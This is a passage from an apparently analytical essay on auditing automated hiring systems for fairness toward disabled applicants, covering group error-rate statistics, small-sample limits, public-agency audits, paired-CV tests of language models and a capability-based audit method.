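Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, treat both problems more generally. They show that when data represent the relevant populations well but reflect existing disparities, equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness. When the process that selects people into the data is biased, comparing groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. On the platform, that would mean finding out who started the test but didn't finish it.

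Using the bad label also repeats the fault of treating typical bodies as the norm, because the earlier test suited people who read by sight.

### A category that averages unlike people

The platform selected 44 of the 90 disabled applicants who don't use screen readers, a rate of 0.49. Compared with non-disabled applicants, their ratio is about 0.98. The ratio for the ten who do use them is zero. The pooled ratio is the weighted average of the two:

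0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.88

The platform could shut out about 18% of disabled applicants before the pooled ratio fell below 0.8, if it treated the others this well. The success of an applicant with diabetes would then conceal the exclusion of a blind applicant, who gains nothing from the other's interview. This differs from the fault of collapsing plural goods, where a person's plenty of one good conceals her own lack of another.

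Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found a similar pattern for sex and age in a system that employers use. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, searches a commercial platform for candidates and sends shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's shortlisting rate was 0.76 of men's for full-time jobs and 0.77 among people aged 46 to 55. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing entirely, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

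The agency's records don't include candidates' skills or experience, so the audit can't establish why these gaps arose. It does show that an overall figure near parity is poor evidence about the groups within it. Disability is also harder to divide into categories than sex or age. An auditor can put nearly everyone into a few age bands, but may need dozens of categories to separate impairments that affect people's use of a web page differently.

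### The conflict with equal precision

The employer might ask a question that neither test answers: how often is the platform right when it recommends someone? The answer is its *precision*, the share of selected applicants who are qualified. With the original labels, this is

non-disabled: 400 / 500 = 0.80

disabled: 32 / 44 = 0.73

The difference matters to applicants as well, because an employer who finds that recommended disabled candidates are less often qualified may come to take such recommendations less seriously. But the platform can't remove the difference and keep equalised odds. To see why, write *q* again for the share of a group with the label "qualified". Then

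precision / (1 − precision) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × [true positive rate / false positive rate]

For non-disabled applicants the right-hand side is 1 × 4 = 4, which corresponds to a precision of 0.80. For disabled applicants it is (0.4 / 0.6) × 4 = 2.67, which corresponds to a precision of 0.73. Equalised odds makes the last term the same for both groups, so if *q* differs between them, no system can satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision unless it selects no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

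The platform could raise precision for disabled applicants to 0.80 by selecting 8 unqualified ones instead of 12. Their false positive rate would then be 0.13, compared with 0.20 for non-disabled applicants, so the platform would be stricter with disabled applicants.

Equalised odds also conflicts with equal selection rates when *q* differs between the groups. Weerts and colleagues trace this conflict to a moral disagreement, which calculation cannot settle. Equal selection rates suit the view that both groups deserve selection equally on average, whatever their labels, while equalised odds suits the view that people with the same label are equally deserving.

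In this example, however, the fairness criteria conflict only because the test was faulty. With the labels corrected, 50 of the 100 disabled applicants are qualified, so *q* is 0.5 in both groups. A platform that selected 40 of those 50 and 10 of the 50 unqualified ones would have equal selection rates, equalised odds and equal precision. An auditor should therefore check the labels before asking an employer to give up one kind of fairness for another.

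Sometimes *q* really will differ. Weerts and her co-authors distinguish what a person knows from her potential to learn it. A blind graduate may know less than her classmates because her university never gave her textbooks she could read. An accessible test would measure that gap accurately, and the employer would then have to decide who should bear the consequences.

### How little ten people can show

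Ten blind applicants took the test and none passed. The highest pass rate that is reasonably compatible with this result is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025

This gives *p* = 0.31, so the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 0 to 31%. The auditor can't tell from the numbers alone whether the page is impossible to use or merely very difficult.

The result is still good evidence that something is wrong. If screen reader users had the same 0.50 chance as non-disabled applicants, ten rejections in a row would happen in about one audit in a thousand. With only three screen reader users, all three would be rejected in one audit in eight. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many other applicants pass. Ten rejections in a row are much less surprising at an employer that selects only 20% of applicants.

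The Barcelona audit includes a similar case. Its data contain 285 entries for candidates recorded as non-binary or other. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of these, or about 10, when the rate for men would have produced 34. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The agency also forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this is weaker evidence of a disparity. It forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate the expected number among 285 entries is between one and two, and there is nearly a one-in-four chance that none would be forwarded.

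The equalised-odds test needs even more people, because the true positive rate uses only those who are qualified. With the old labels, the auditor can't calculate it for screen reader users at all, since none of them counts as qualified and the formula becomes 0 / 0. For the whole disabled group, suppose the auditor wants to detect a true positive rate of 0.7 when the other group's is 0.8. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding a real gap of this size. The standard formula for the number of qualified people in each group is

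*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 293

The 0.75 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen risks. The employer's records contain only 40 disabled applicants labelled "qualified". The 500 qualified non-disabled applicants in the comparison group help, but the auditor would still need about 200 qualified disabled applicants. With 40, she would miss a gap of this size about two times in three.

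Even the pooled disparate-impact ratio of 0.88 is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70, which is well below the four-fifths threshold, to about 1.11, which favours disabled applicants. An auditor who reports the ratio without the interval overstates its precision.

### Testing smaller groups

When an average is misleading, auditors can calculate separate rates for people with different impairments or for users of different software. Grouping by software is better here, because two people with the same eye condition may read the page in different ways. Separate rates would have shown that the ten blind applicants were excluded.

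The more groups an auditor tests, the more false alarms she should expect. If she tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the platform treats them all fairly, she should expect one false alarm. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor ranks the groups from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. With 20 groups, she compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the next with twice that, and so on. She then flags every group down to the last one whose *p*-value is within its limit. The screen reader users, with a *p*-value of about 0.001, would still be flagged.

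The proof that this works assumes that no one belongs to two groups. That assumption suits age bands better than impairments, because a deafblind applicant belongs with both deaf and blind applicants. If an auditor gives her a separate group, she will usually be the only person in it.

### Intervals and tolerances

Tang, Xie and their co-authors also offer a way to compute confidence intervals for group gaps without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. The auditor starts by giving every record equal weight. For each possible size of the gap, she works out how much the weights would have to change to produce it. The interval contains the sizes that need only a small change. In simulated audits with 2,000 to 8,000 records, the method's 95% intervals contained the true values 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for intervals from the bootstrap, a common method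 that repeatedly resamples the data.

This is an improvement for large groups. But the simulated groups were equal in size, and the smallest had about 200 members. The method also assumes that outcomes vary within each group. All ten screen reader users failed, so the method can't produce a usable interval for them, although the simple calculation above can.

The method's rule for issuing certificates is more worrying, because Tang and colleagues would certify a model as fair if the interval includes zero, meaning that there may be no gap. A standard interval for the difference between the platform's two selection rates runs from −0.16 to 0.04, so the platform would get a certificate under the same rule. The fewer disabled people apply, the wider the interval becomes and the easier the certificate is to obtain. A platform could therefore do better in an audit by discouraging disabled people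 from applying. An auditor who wants to certify fairness should require the whole interval to fall within an acceptable range, though intervals for small groups will seldom be narrow enough.

A later method partly does this by testing whether a gap exceeds what the auditor will tolerate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) provides one test for certifying a violation and others for screening. With enough data, the certifying test wrongly declares a violation no more than 5% of the time. The screening tests raise more false alarms but miss fewer real violations. At the settings used in the simulations, the more sensitive screening test would raise an alarm about 13% of the time when the gap was exactly at the tolerated limit.

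Screening suits disability better, because a missed barrier can keep people out of jobs, while a false alarm may take the auditor an afternoon of trying the page with a screen reader. But an auditor who fails to certify a violation hasn't shown that the platform is fair, and an employer shouldn't be allowed to advertise the result as proof that it is.

### Combining several years

If the employer kept its records for five years and none of 50 screen reader users passed, the upper end of the confidence interval would fall from 31% to 7%. For rare impairments, combining years may be the only way to get a useful estimate.

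Averaging over several years assumes that the platform treats people in much the same way from year to year. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether the agency had become fairer or competition for jobs had changed. Either way, an average over the whole period would describe neither 2017 nor 2022.

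The risk is greater with a web page because a single software update can create or remove a barrier. Suppose no blind applicant passes in the first two years, then the developers repair the page and half pass in each of the next three. With ten blind applicants a year, the combined rate is 15 / 50 = 0.30, which was not the true chance of passing in any year. The auditor should note when the page changed and combine only the years between changes. She would need nearly four years of records to detect a fall in the true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.7, even though the comparison group would also grow, and the page may well change in that time.

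### Testing people again with an accommodation

Larger samples don't correct bad labels. If every blind applicant is labelled "not qualified", an audit of ten thousand blind applicants will produce the same wrong result as a smaller audit, with a narrower confidence interval.

The direct remedy is to offer the applicants an accessible test or a sample of the work, and to use the result as the new label. The label would then measure whether someone can do the job with reasonable accommodation, which is what the employer needs to know. In the example, relabelling would change ten supposed true negatives to false negatives and reveal the true positive rate of 0.64.

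Retesting only disabled applicants would bias the comparison, though. Some of the 500 non-disabled applicants labelled "not qualified" may also be qualified, and perhaps did badly because they were ill on the day. Correcting mistakes in only one group may exaggerate the gap. The auditor could avoid this by retesting a random sample of rejected applicants from both groups, as well as everyone who uses a screen reader.

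The new labels will be accurate only if the accommodation works. A hurriedly recorded audio version that doesn't let applicants return to earlier questions might fail a capable person again. The auditor should ask applicants whether the second test worked for them before treating their scores as accurate.

### Looking into single cases

An auditor can also examine individual decisions, using the procedure in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. She changes an applicant's protected characteristics to those of the advantaged group, runs the model again and compares the scores. She flags the cases where the decision changes and ranks them by how far the score moved, so that someone can review the largest changes first.

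On the platform, this would find nothing if she changed only the applicant's disability status, because the model never receives it. She would have to change something that the barrier affects, such as the time taken. Imagine that the model gives two points for each correct answer, takes off one for each minute and selects people who score at least 40. A blind applicant gets 38 answers right in 45 minutes:

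2 × 38 − 45 = 31

With the sighted applicants' average time of 25 minutes, her score would be

2 × 38 − 25 = 51

The decision changes, so the auditor has found a likely cause in a single case without a comparison group. But the calculation assumes that the page only slowed the applicant down. If her screen reader also couldn't read a chart, she may have lost points for wrong answers too, which the auditor would discover by watching her take the test but not from the calculation.

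A single case can show that a barrier exists and how it works, which a selection rate can't. It doesn't show how many people face the barrier, and someone has to notice it, though auditors can also create cases by submitting applications from matched fictitious applicants who differ only in disability. For a very small group, investigating cases is often the only way an auditor can learn anything.

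### Audits of public agencies

Few auditors have published results for disabled people. The Barcelona audit is one of the most thorough audits of a hiring system, but the agency's records cover sex, age, country of origin and education, not disability. The audit's evidence on misleading averages and on change over time therefore applies to disabled people only by analogy.

The public employment service in Flanders uses a model to predict which jobseekers will be out of work for a long time. According to Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Desiere and Struyven compared groups, including disabled people, by the ratio of their false positive rates. A false positive here is a person whom the model classed as high-risk but who went on to find work. They found that the model was more likely to predict a high risk for disabled people, older people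 and people of non-Belgian origin. The model was more accurate overall than a simple set of rules, but it produced greater inequality between groups. The size of that inequality depended heavily on the cut-off for "high-risk".

In Desiere and Struyven (2020), *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, people of foreign origin who found a job were 2.6 times as likely to have been wrongly classed as high-risk when the model was at its most accurate. This is the best-known figure from the research, but it concerns origin, so it would be a mistake to quote it for disability. A high-risk label may bring a jobseeker extra help as well as low expectations, so a higher error rate doesn't by itself show that disabled people lost out.

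The closest official audit with published numbers comes from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) examines a model used to detect fraud in requests for early payments. A member of staff approves or refuses each request that the model rates as high-risk. The analysis covers requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, with no more than one per claimant.

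DWP had planned to use claimants' answers to optional questions about disability and other protected characteristics, but it does so only when at least 70% of people answer. Too few of the claimants the model referred did, so DWP published no result for disability. The threshold guards against drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative minority, but it also brings back the fault of leaving people out, because the model still scores disabled claimants whether or not they answer.

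Instead, DWP compared people who had reported an illness on their claim with people who hadn't. The question covers disabilities, illnesses and ongoing conditions together, and DWP warns that the answers can't be used as a proxy for disability as the Equality Act defines it.

| Measure | Reported an illness, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Share of requests that the model referred to staff | 0.37 |
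| Share of those referrals that staff then refused | 0.55 |

Being selected is a burden here, so the first ratio favours people who reported an illness. The second is a ratio of precisions, and it means that when the model did refer someone with an illness, it was right much less often. Both ratios fall outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that DWP uses to identify notable differences. DWP still judged the outcome "good" because both ratios point in the same direction.

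That reasoning is too generous, because the two ratios don't settle which group suffers more wrongful referrals. That depends on the underlying rates, and the tables give only ratios. If staff refused 60% of the referred requests from other claimants, they refused 33% of those from people with an illness, who would then be about 0.6 times as likely as others to be wrongly referred. If staff refused 90% of the other claimants' referred requests, people with an illness would be nearly twice as likely as others to be wrongly referred. Each wrongful referral may do little harm, since the median delay for people whom staff later approved was one day.

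DWP's labels deserve the same suspicion as the platform's. The department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the payment. Someone too ill to send in documents might be refused for that reason, and her case would then count as fraud the model successfully detected.

An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, did find statistically significant disparities for disability in both referrals and outcomes, as it did for every other protected characteristic it covered, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Statistical significance doesn't show which group was worse off, or by how much. It is also unclear how well the analysis identified disabled people. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP has used reported illness as a proxy for disability, which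 DWP warned against in 2025.

DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated as low-risk, without telling them how the model rated each one. This is worth copying because it lets DWP look for fraud that the model missed and, with enough cases, could let it estimate true and false positive rates for people with and without a reported illness. The hiring platform could do something similar by asking employers to interview a random sample of the applicants it rejects, in a format accessible to each applicant.

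## Testing language models with paired profiles and questions

An auditor can learn something about how a model treats disabled applicants without waiting for any to apply. She writes two CVs that are identical except that one mentions a disability, gives both to the model and compares the results. Researchers have run such paired tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Recruiters use these models to summarise and rank CVs.

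The auditor needs no disability records, because she decides which CVs mention a disability. The ADA's ban on asking job applicants about disability, which *HireWatch* (2026) reprints, doesn't stop her, because she invented the applicants. She can also create as many applicants with a rare impairment as she needs. Group error rates show very little when only ten blind people apply, but she can write a thousand CVs that mention blindness.

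The method comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers answer job advertisements with matched applications and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of nearly all such experiments published between 2005 and 2020. The reviewers found discrimination against disabled candidates at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

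Suppose the hiring platform adds a language model that scores each CV out of 100. The auditor takes a CV, adds membership of a blind students' society to a copy, and calculates

effect of the cue = average score with the cue − average score without it

If the average score is 79 with the cue and 81 without it, the cue lowers the applicant's score by two points. Nothing else in the CV has changed, so the auditor knows the cue caused the difference, whereas she could not learn the cause from a gap in selection rates.

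### A student's CV and GPT-4

The best-known test of this kind for disability is in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, by Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024). They used the CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student researcher. One version of the CV left out everything related to disability. Each of the others added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation, all connected with a named disability. The team asked GPT-4 to rank each of these against the plain CV ten times. They then repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and to apply principles of disability justice.

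| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (out of 10) | Ranked first by customised GPT-4 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability", unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total (out of 60) | 15 | 37 |

The longer CV was the stronger one, so a fair ranking would have put it first every time. Glazko and her co-authors also checked that GPT-4 didn't penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. When the model explained its rankings, it sometimes described the candidate's research as narrow, although the research was the same in both CVs. (Such explanations are generated text too, and may not describe how the model reached its ranking.)

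The instructions helped deaf candidates a great deal but did not help candidates with depression, so an employer can't assume that a fairness instruction works for every impairment. The experiment was small, though, and all sixty rankings concern one person's CV and one job. When the researchers gave GPT-4 two identical CVs, it declared a tie in only seven cases out of ten, and the results for blindness and unspecified disability were not clearly worse than that.

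### Choosing the cue

An award is a realistic cue, because few people write "I am disabled" on a CV. But it can also show an interest in advocacy, and GPT-4 may have marked the student down partly for that. An auditor could check by adding the same four kinds of item for another cause.

Keita and colleagues ran a similar test for gender, using male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Five models, each prompted to act as two kinds of recruiter, estimated a higher average salary for the men in all ten combinations. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions, the remaining differences accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

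A direct statement about disability is a cleaner cue than an indirect one. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) invented sets of three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. In each set, one candidate answered "yes" to a question about disability, one answered "no" and one declined to answer. They asked five small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B) to pick one candidate for each of 16 occupations. They varied the wording and the candidates' order, and collected 102,000 samples.

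All five models picked the candidate without a disability most often, so candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability still had a worse chance than those who answered "no". Llama and Mistral picked the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who answered "yes", while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. In one explanation, Mistral inferred that the candidate without a disability had "built a career without needing accommodations" and might be more adaptable.

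The direction of these results is clear, but a forced choice can exaggerate their practical importance. When a model must choose between otherwise identical candidates, a slight bias can decide every case. On the hiring platform, a penalty of two points would always put a blind applicant behind her non-disabled twin if the same profile always received the same score. But suppose disabled applicants' scores would otherwise be spread evenly between 50 and 90, and the cut-off is 70. The penalty would then reduce their selection rate from 50% to 45%. If non-disabled applicants have the same spread of scores and no penalty, the disparate-impact ratio is 0.9. This is above the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor who checked only that threshold would miss a penalty that the paired test reveals.

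An employer can easily hide a candidate's answer to a disability question from the model, but the model could still infer it from awards, societies and gaps in employment, which are harder to remove completely. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) gives this as the reason hiding the information fails disabled candidates.

### How many times to ask

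Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different scores. An auditor has to measure this variation before she attributes a difference to the cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a study of medical advice, reports that changing the patient's stated race or sex made a difference of 0.504 to the severity ratings from one model, Ministral-3 14B, while repeating an identical request made a difference of 0.505. When the researchers fixed the model's random choices by using the same "seed" for both versions of the request, the difference between them fell to 0.101.

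Suppose the platform's scores for a single CV have a standard deviation of 6 points from one run to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point penalty, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs this many runs of each version:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 2² ≈ 141

With ten runs, her estimate would be uncertain by about five points either way. Each run takes seconds, so she can do 141. Running 141 different CVs once in each version would be better still, because it would take the same time and cover more kinds of career.

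Repeating a test doesn't remove errors that come from its design. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that the order in which a model receives two CVs significantly changes which one it selects, so an auditor should show every pair in both orders. The permitted answers can also matter, because a model that isn't allowed to declare a tie has to select one of the candidates. *Beyond the Name* (2026) attempts to separate real discrimination from artefacts of this kind.

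### Scoring what a model writes about people

An applicant may get a fair score from a model that describes her in insulting terms. To study the descriptions, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. One candidate profile mentioned no identity. Another 46 said that the candidate was blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, in most cases adding a gender, nationality or caste. With five conversations per profile for each model and each of two jobs, the total was

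47 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 2,820

The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting a candidate's competence, offering unrequested help or valuing her as a symbol of diversity. They found at least one in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% for the profile that mentioned no identity. The harms varied with the disability. Models often described blind candidates' competence as dependent on technology, and they portrayed autistic candidates as having extraordinary powers. Gemini, for example, described a developer "who writes bug-free code". Three of the harms can affect any marginalised group, and these rose by between 10% and 51% when the profile also gave a marginalised gender or caste, compared with 6% for a dominant one.

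The 99.7% figure is less damning than it looks. Five of the eight harms are specific to disability, so they are unlikely to come up in a conversation about someone with no stated disability. The definitions are also broad. The researchers counted GPT-4.1's remark that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" as a harm, because it treats technology as a fix for disability. A blind applicant might well find this condescending, but she would be worse off with an employer who never thought about screen readers. The comparisons between disabled candidates are more convincing, because all eight harms could occur in every conversation. None of these figures measures which candidates would have been hired.

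### Questions from disabled users

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) used paired questions to test how models answer disabled people. They wrote 234 ordinary questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, then made nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability, 2,106 in all. For example, "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" became a question from a person with speech impairments. They put the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

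Three automated tools scored each answer. One measured how favourably the answer portrayed people, another counted positive and negative words, and the third, a language model, rated accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. For five of the nine types, the table gives the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% worse.

| Disability in the question | Less favourable portrayal | More negative tone | Lower quality |
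|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Hearing | 61% | 67% | 42% |
| Mobility | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Vision | 61% | 52% | 37% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 47% | 44% | 37% |

Answer quality fell in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Some answers were plainly wrong. Models recommended screen readers to deaf people and captions to blind people, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

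The percentages are hard to interpret because they count falls in the score but not rises. If scores moved up and down at random, many pairs would still show a fall. Average quality did drop for every model, so chance isn't the whole explanation, but the size of the problem depends on the threshold for counting a pair as worse. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, Panda and colleagues found that 85% of pairs counted as worse with a threshold of 1%, but only 12% did at 20%. The disability versions are also more specific, which may make them harder to answer well. And a tool that counts negative words may give an answer a lower score for discussing an impairment frankly.

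### When the same answer is the wrong answer

AccessEval compares the quality of the two answers, so it at least allows them to differ. A test that requires identical answers would be useless for many questions disabled people ask.

Suppose the hiring platform has a chatbot that explains how to take the timed test. A sighted applicant asks how to submit her answers, and the chatbot tells her to click the blue button at the bottom right. A blind applicant who says she uses a screen reader gets the same reply. An auditor who treated every difference in replies as bias would approve this chatbot and object to one that gave the blind applicant keyboard commands.

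In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward identical treatment. They wrote 16,000 questions of their own, half of which call for a distinction between groups and half of which don't, and they defined two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

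contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none is called for)

If the platform's chatbot answers 100 questions of each kind, and distinguishes correctly in 60 of the first kind and wrongly in 20 of the second, it scores 60 / 100 = 0.6 on difference awareness and 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75 on contextual awareness. A chatbot that treated everyone identically would score zero on difference awareness.

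In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness. The questions cover race, sex and religion as well as disability, and the researchers didn't publish separate results for each, so the scores don't show how the models do on disability alone.

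Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated part of the test on ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. Having each model first decide whether a question needed a distinction, and then answer it, gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the first step was unreliable. GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation as needing a distinction, when the correct figure was 50% for both. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model to decide which standard applies.

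Zhang's team labelled the two options "Liberty" and "Difference", after Rawls's principles of justice. The second label fits only loosely, since Rawls's difference principle doesn't address when a chatbot should give two people different instructions.

A proposal by Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, is more useful here. They separate *morally arbitrary* factors, which should not affect how much a person benefits, from *morally decisive* ones, which can justify a difference. People who are alike in the decisive factors should have the same chances of benefit, whatever their arbitrary characteristics. The same impairment can be arbitrary in one task and decisive in another:

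| What the platform's model does | Role of the disability | What the auditor should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a blind applicant's CV | Arbitrary, if she can do the job with an accommodation | Her score with and without the cue |
| Explains how to take the test | Decisive, because it affects which instructions work | Whether each applicant can follow her instructions |
| Judges a year out of work for cancer treatment | Decisive, because it explains the gap | The score with an explained gap and the score with no gap |

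The last row shows that identical treatment can be wrong even in scoring. If the model takes off ten points for every gap, adding the words "cancer treatment" doesn't change the score, and a simple paired test finds no bias.

Personal advice is harder to classify. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers to everyday dilemmas from six models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They ran each scenario ten times with a statement that the user was autistic and ten times without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline a social invitation in 74% of cases when they said they were autistic and 16% when they didn't. On average across the models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely.

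The change in advice could reflect prejudice, or it could be helpful to someone who finds parties exhausting. The researchers showed examples of the models' answers to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". The paired test had measured the change in advice very precisely, but it couldn't show whether the change was welcome.

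### Disabled people and automated raters

Most large paired tests use software to judge the answers, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compares four language models with disabled people as judges of ableist comments. Gemini rated the comments as less ableist than disabled people did, and Claude rated them as more ableist. GPT-4 and Llama came close to the human ratings. However, Claude and Llama gave comments that weren't ableist ratings that were too high. For instance, disabled raters saw nothing ableist in a comment about the effect of a slur on people with dwarfism, but a model that reacts to the slur itself will rate the comment as ableist. Claude's ratings of ableism also had a correlation of 0.96 with its ratings of general toxicity, so it was hardly measuring ableism separately.

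Disabled people also disagree with one another about what is ableist. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in India rated remarks as more ableist than disabled people in the United States did, yet the Indian participants saw some remarks about how positive disabled people are as sincere encouragement. An auditor who recruits disabled judges should choose people from the places where employers will use the system and report their disagreements as well as their average rating.

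Software can still help once people have decided what to look for. Four experts with experience of disability helped Phutane and colleagues refine their list of harms. Three of the researchers then practised applying the list, and their agreement rose over three rounds from 0.37 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They compared GPT-5-chat's labels with these human labels before using it to label the remaining conversations. Standard toxicity filters, which were not designed for this purpose, flagged none of the conversations.

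The judge in AccessEval also agreed closely with three human annotators, with a correlation of 0.84. That is good enough for finding factual mistakes, such as recommending a screen reader to a deaf student, but the people who would receive an answer should judge whether it is patronising.

### Old models and new ones

An employer who buys a screening tool in late 2026 will probably get a newer model than any in the hiring experiments on disability. Glazko's team tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and the newest models in ABLEIST date from 2025. Wohn's study appeared in 2026 but also used older models. Zhang's study included a 2026 model but doesn't isolate disability. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) offers a way to distinguish superficial from structural changes in a model's answers when its instructions mention neurodivergence. It involves no human participants,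 so it can't show whether neurodivergent people find the changed answers better.

Older results may be wrong about even the direction of bias in current models. Keita's team cite one study that found less bias on explicit attributes such as race and gender in recent models, and another in which models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Bias about disability may or may not have changed in the same way. The auditor should therefore run new pairs whenever the platform changes its model. She should also run them through the platform itself, because its instructions and screening rules can alter what the model does. *Can AI Judge You?* similarly argues for auditing the whole configured system.

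### What the pairs leave untested

Suppose the auditor sends 500 pairs of CVs through the platform and finds no penalty for blindness. This is good evidence that the model doesn't react to that cue in CVs of that kind. In capability terms, she has checked for one social conversion factor, prejudice in the scoring. But the invented applicants don't have to find the submit button, so her audit doesn't check the environmental factor, and all ten blind applicants could still fail the timed test.

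The chatbot's paired profiles have a similar gap. A blind applicant who doesn't mention her blindness gets the standard answer about the blue button. The auditor compares that answer with the one for people who disclose, and may find that disclosure improves it, but she assumes that the standard answer is adequate for everyone who doesn't disclose. She repeats the fault of taking typical bodies as the norm, because she uses the profile that mentions no disability as her benchmark.

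A chatbot's answer to a user who discloses a disability may be correct and still not help. For example, the chatbot may give the blind applicant the right keyboard command for a button that doesn't respond to the keyboard. The auditor can discover this only by having someone who uses a screen reader try to submit the test.

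## Building a capability measure for one system

Selection rates and paired profiles cannot show whether a particular person can use the hiring platform's test. To find out, an auditor has to decide which opportunities matter and then collect evidence about who has them.

### Lundgard's five steps

Lundgard sets out a process for doing this, extrapolated from Murphy and Gardoni's *Design, Risk and Capabilities* (2012):

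1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people the system affects.
2. Choose an indicator for each capability, such as a count, a rating or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator into a score from 0 (lowest achievement) to 1 (highest). This step is optional, because some testimony loses its meaning when someone turns it into a number.
4. Combine the scores.
5. Redesign the system until everyone affected reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

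An auditor who stops after scoring has a separate figure for each capability and hasn't yet had to weigh one against another.

Lundgard limits the measure to shortfalls that the system itself causes. For example, an audit of the platform wouldn't count what a blind graduate missed because her university's textbooks were inaccessible. The participants can still consider wider effects on society, and they may conclude that nobody should build the system.

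### Choosing the capabilities

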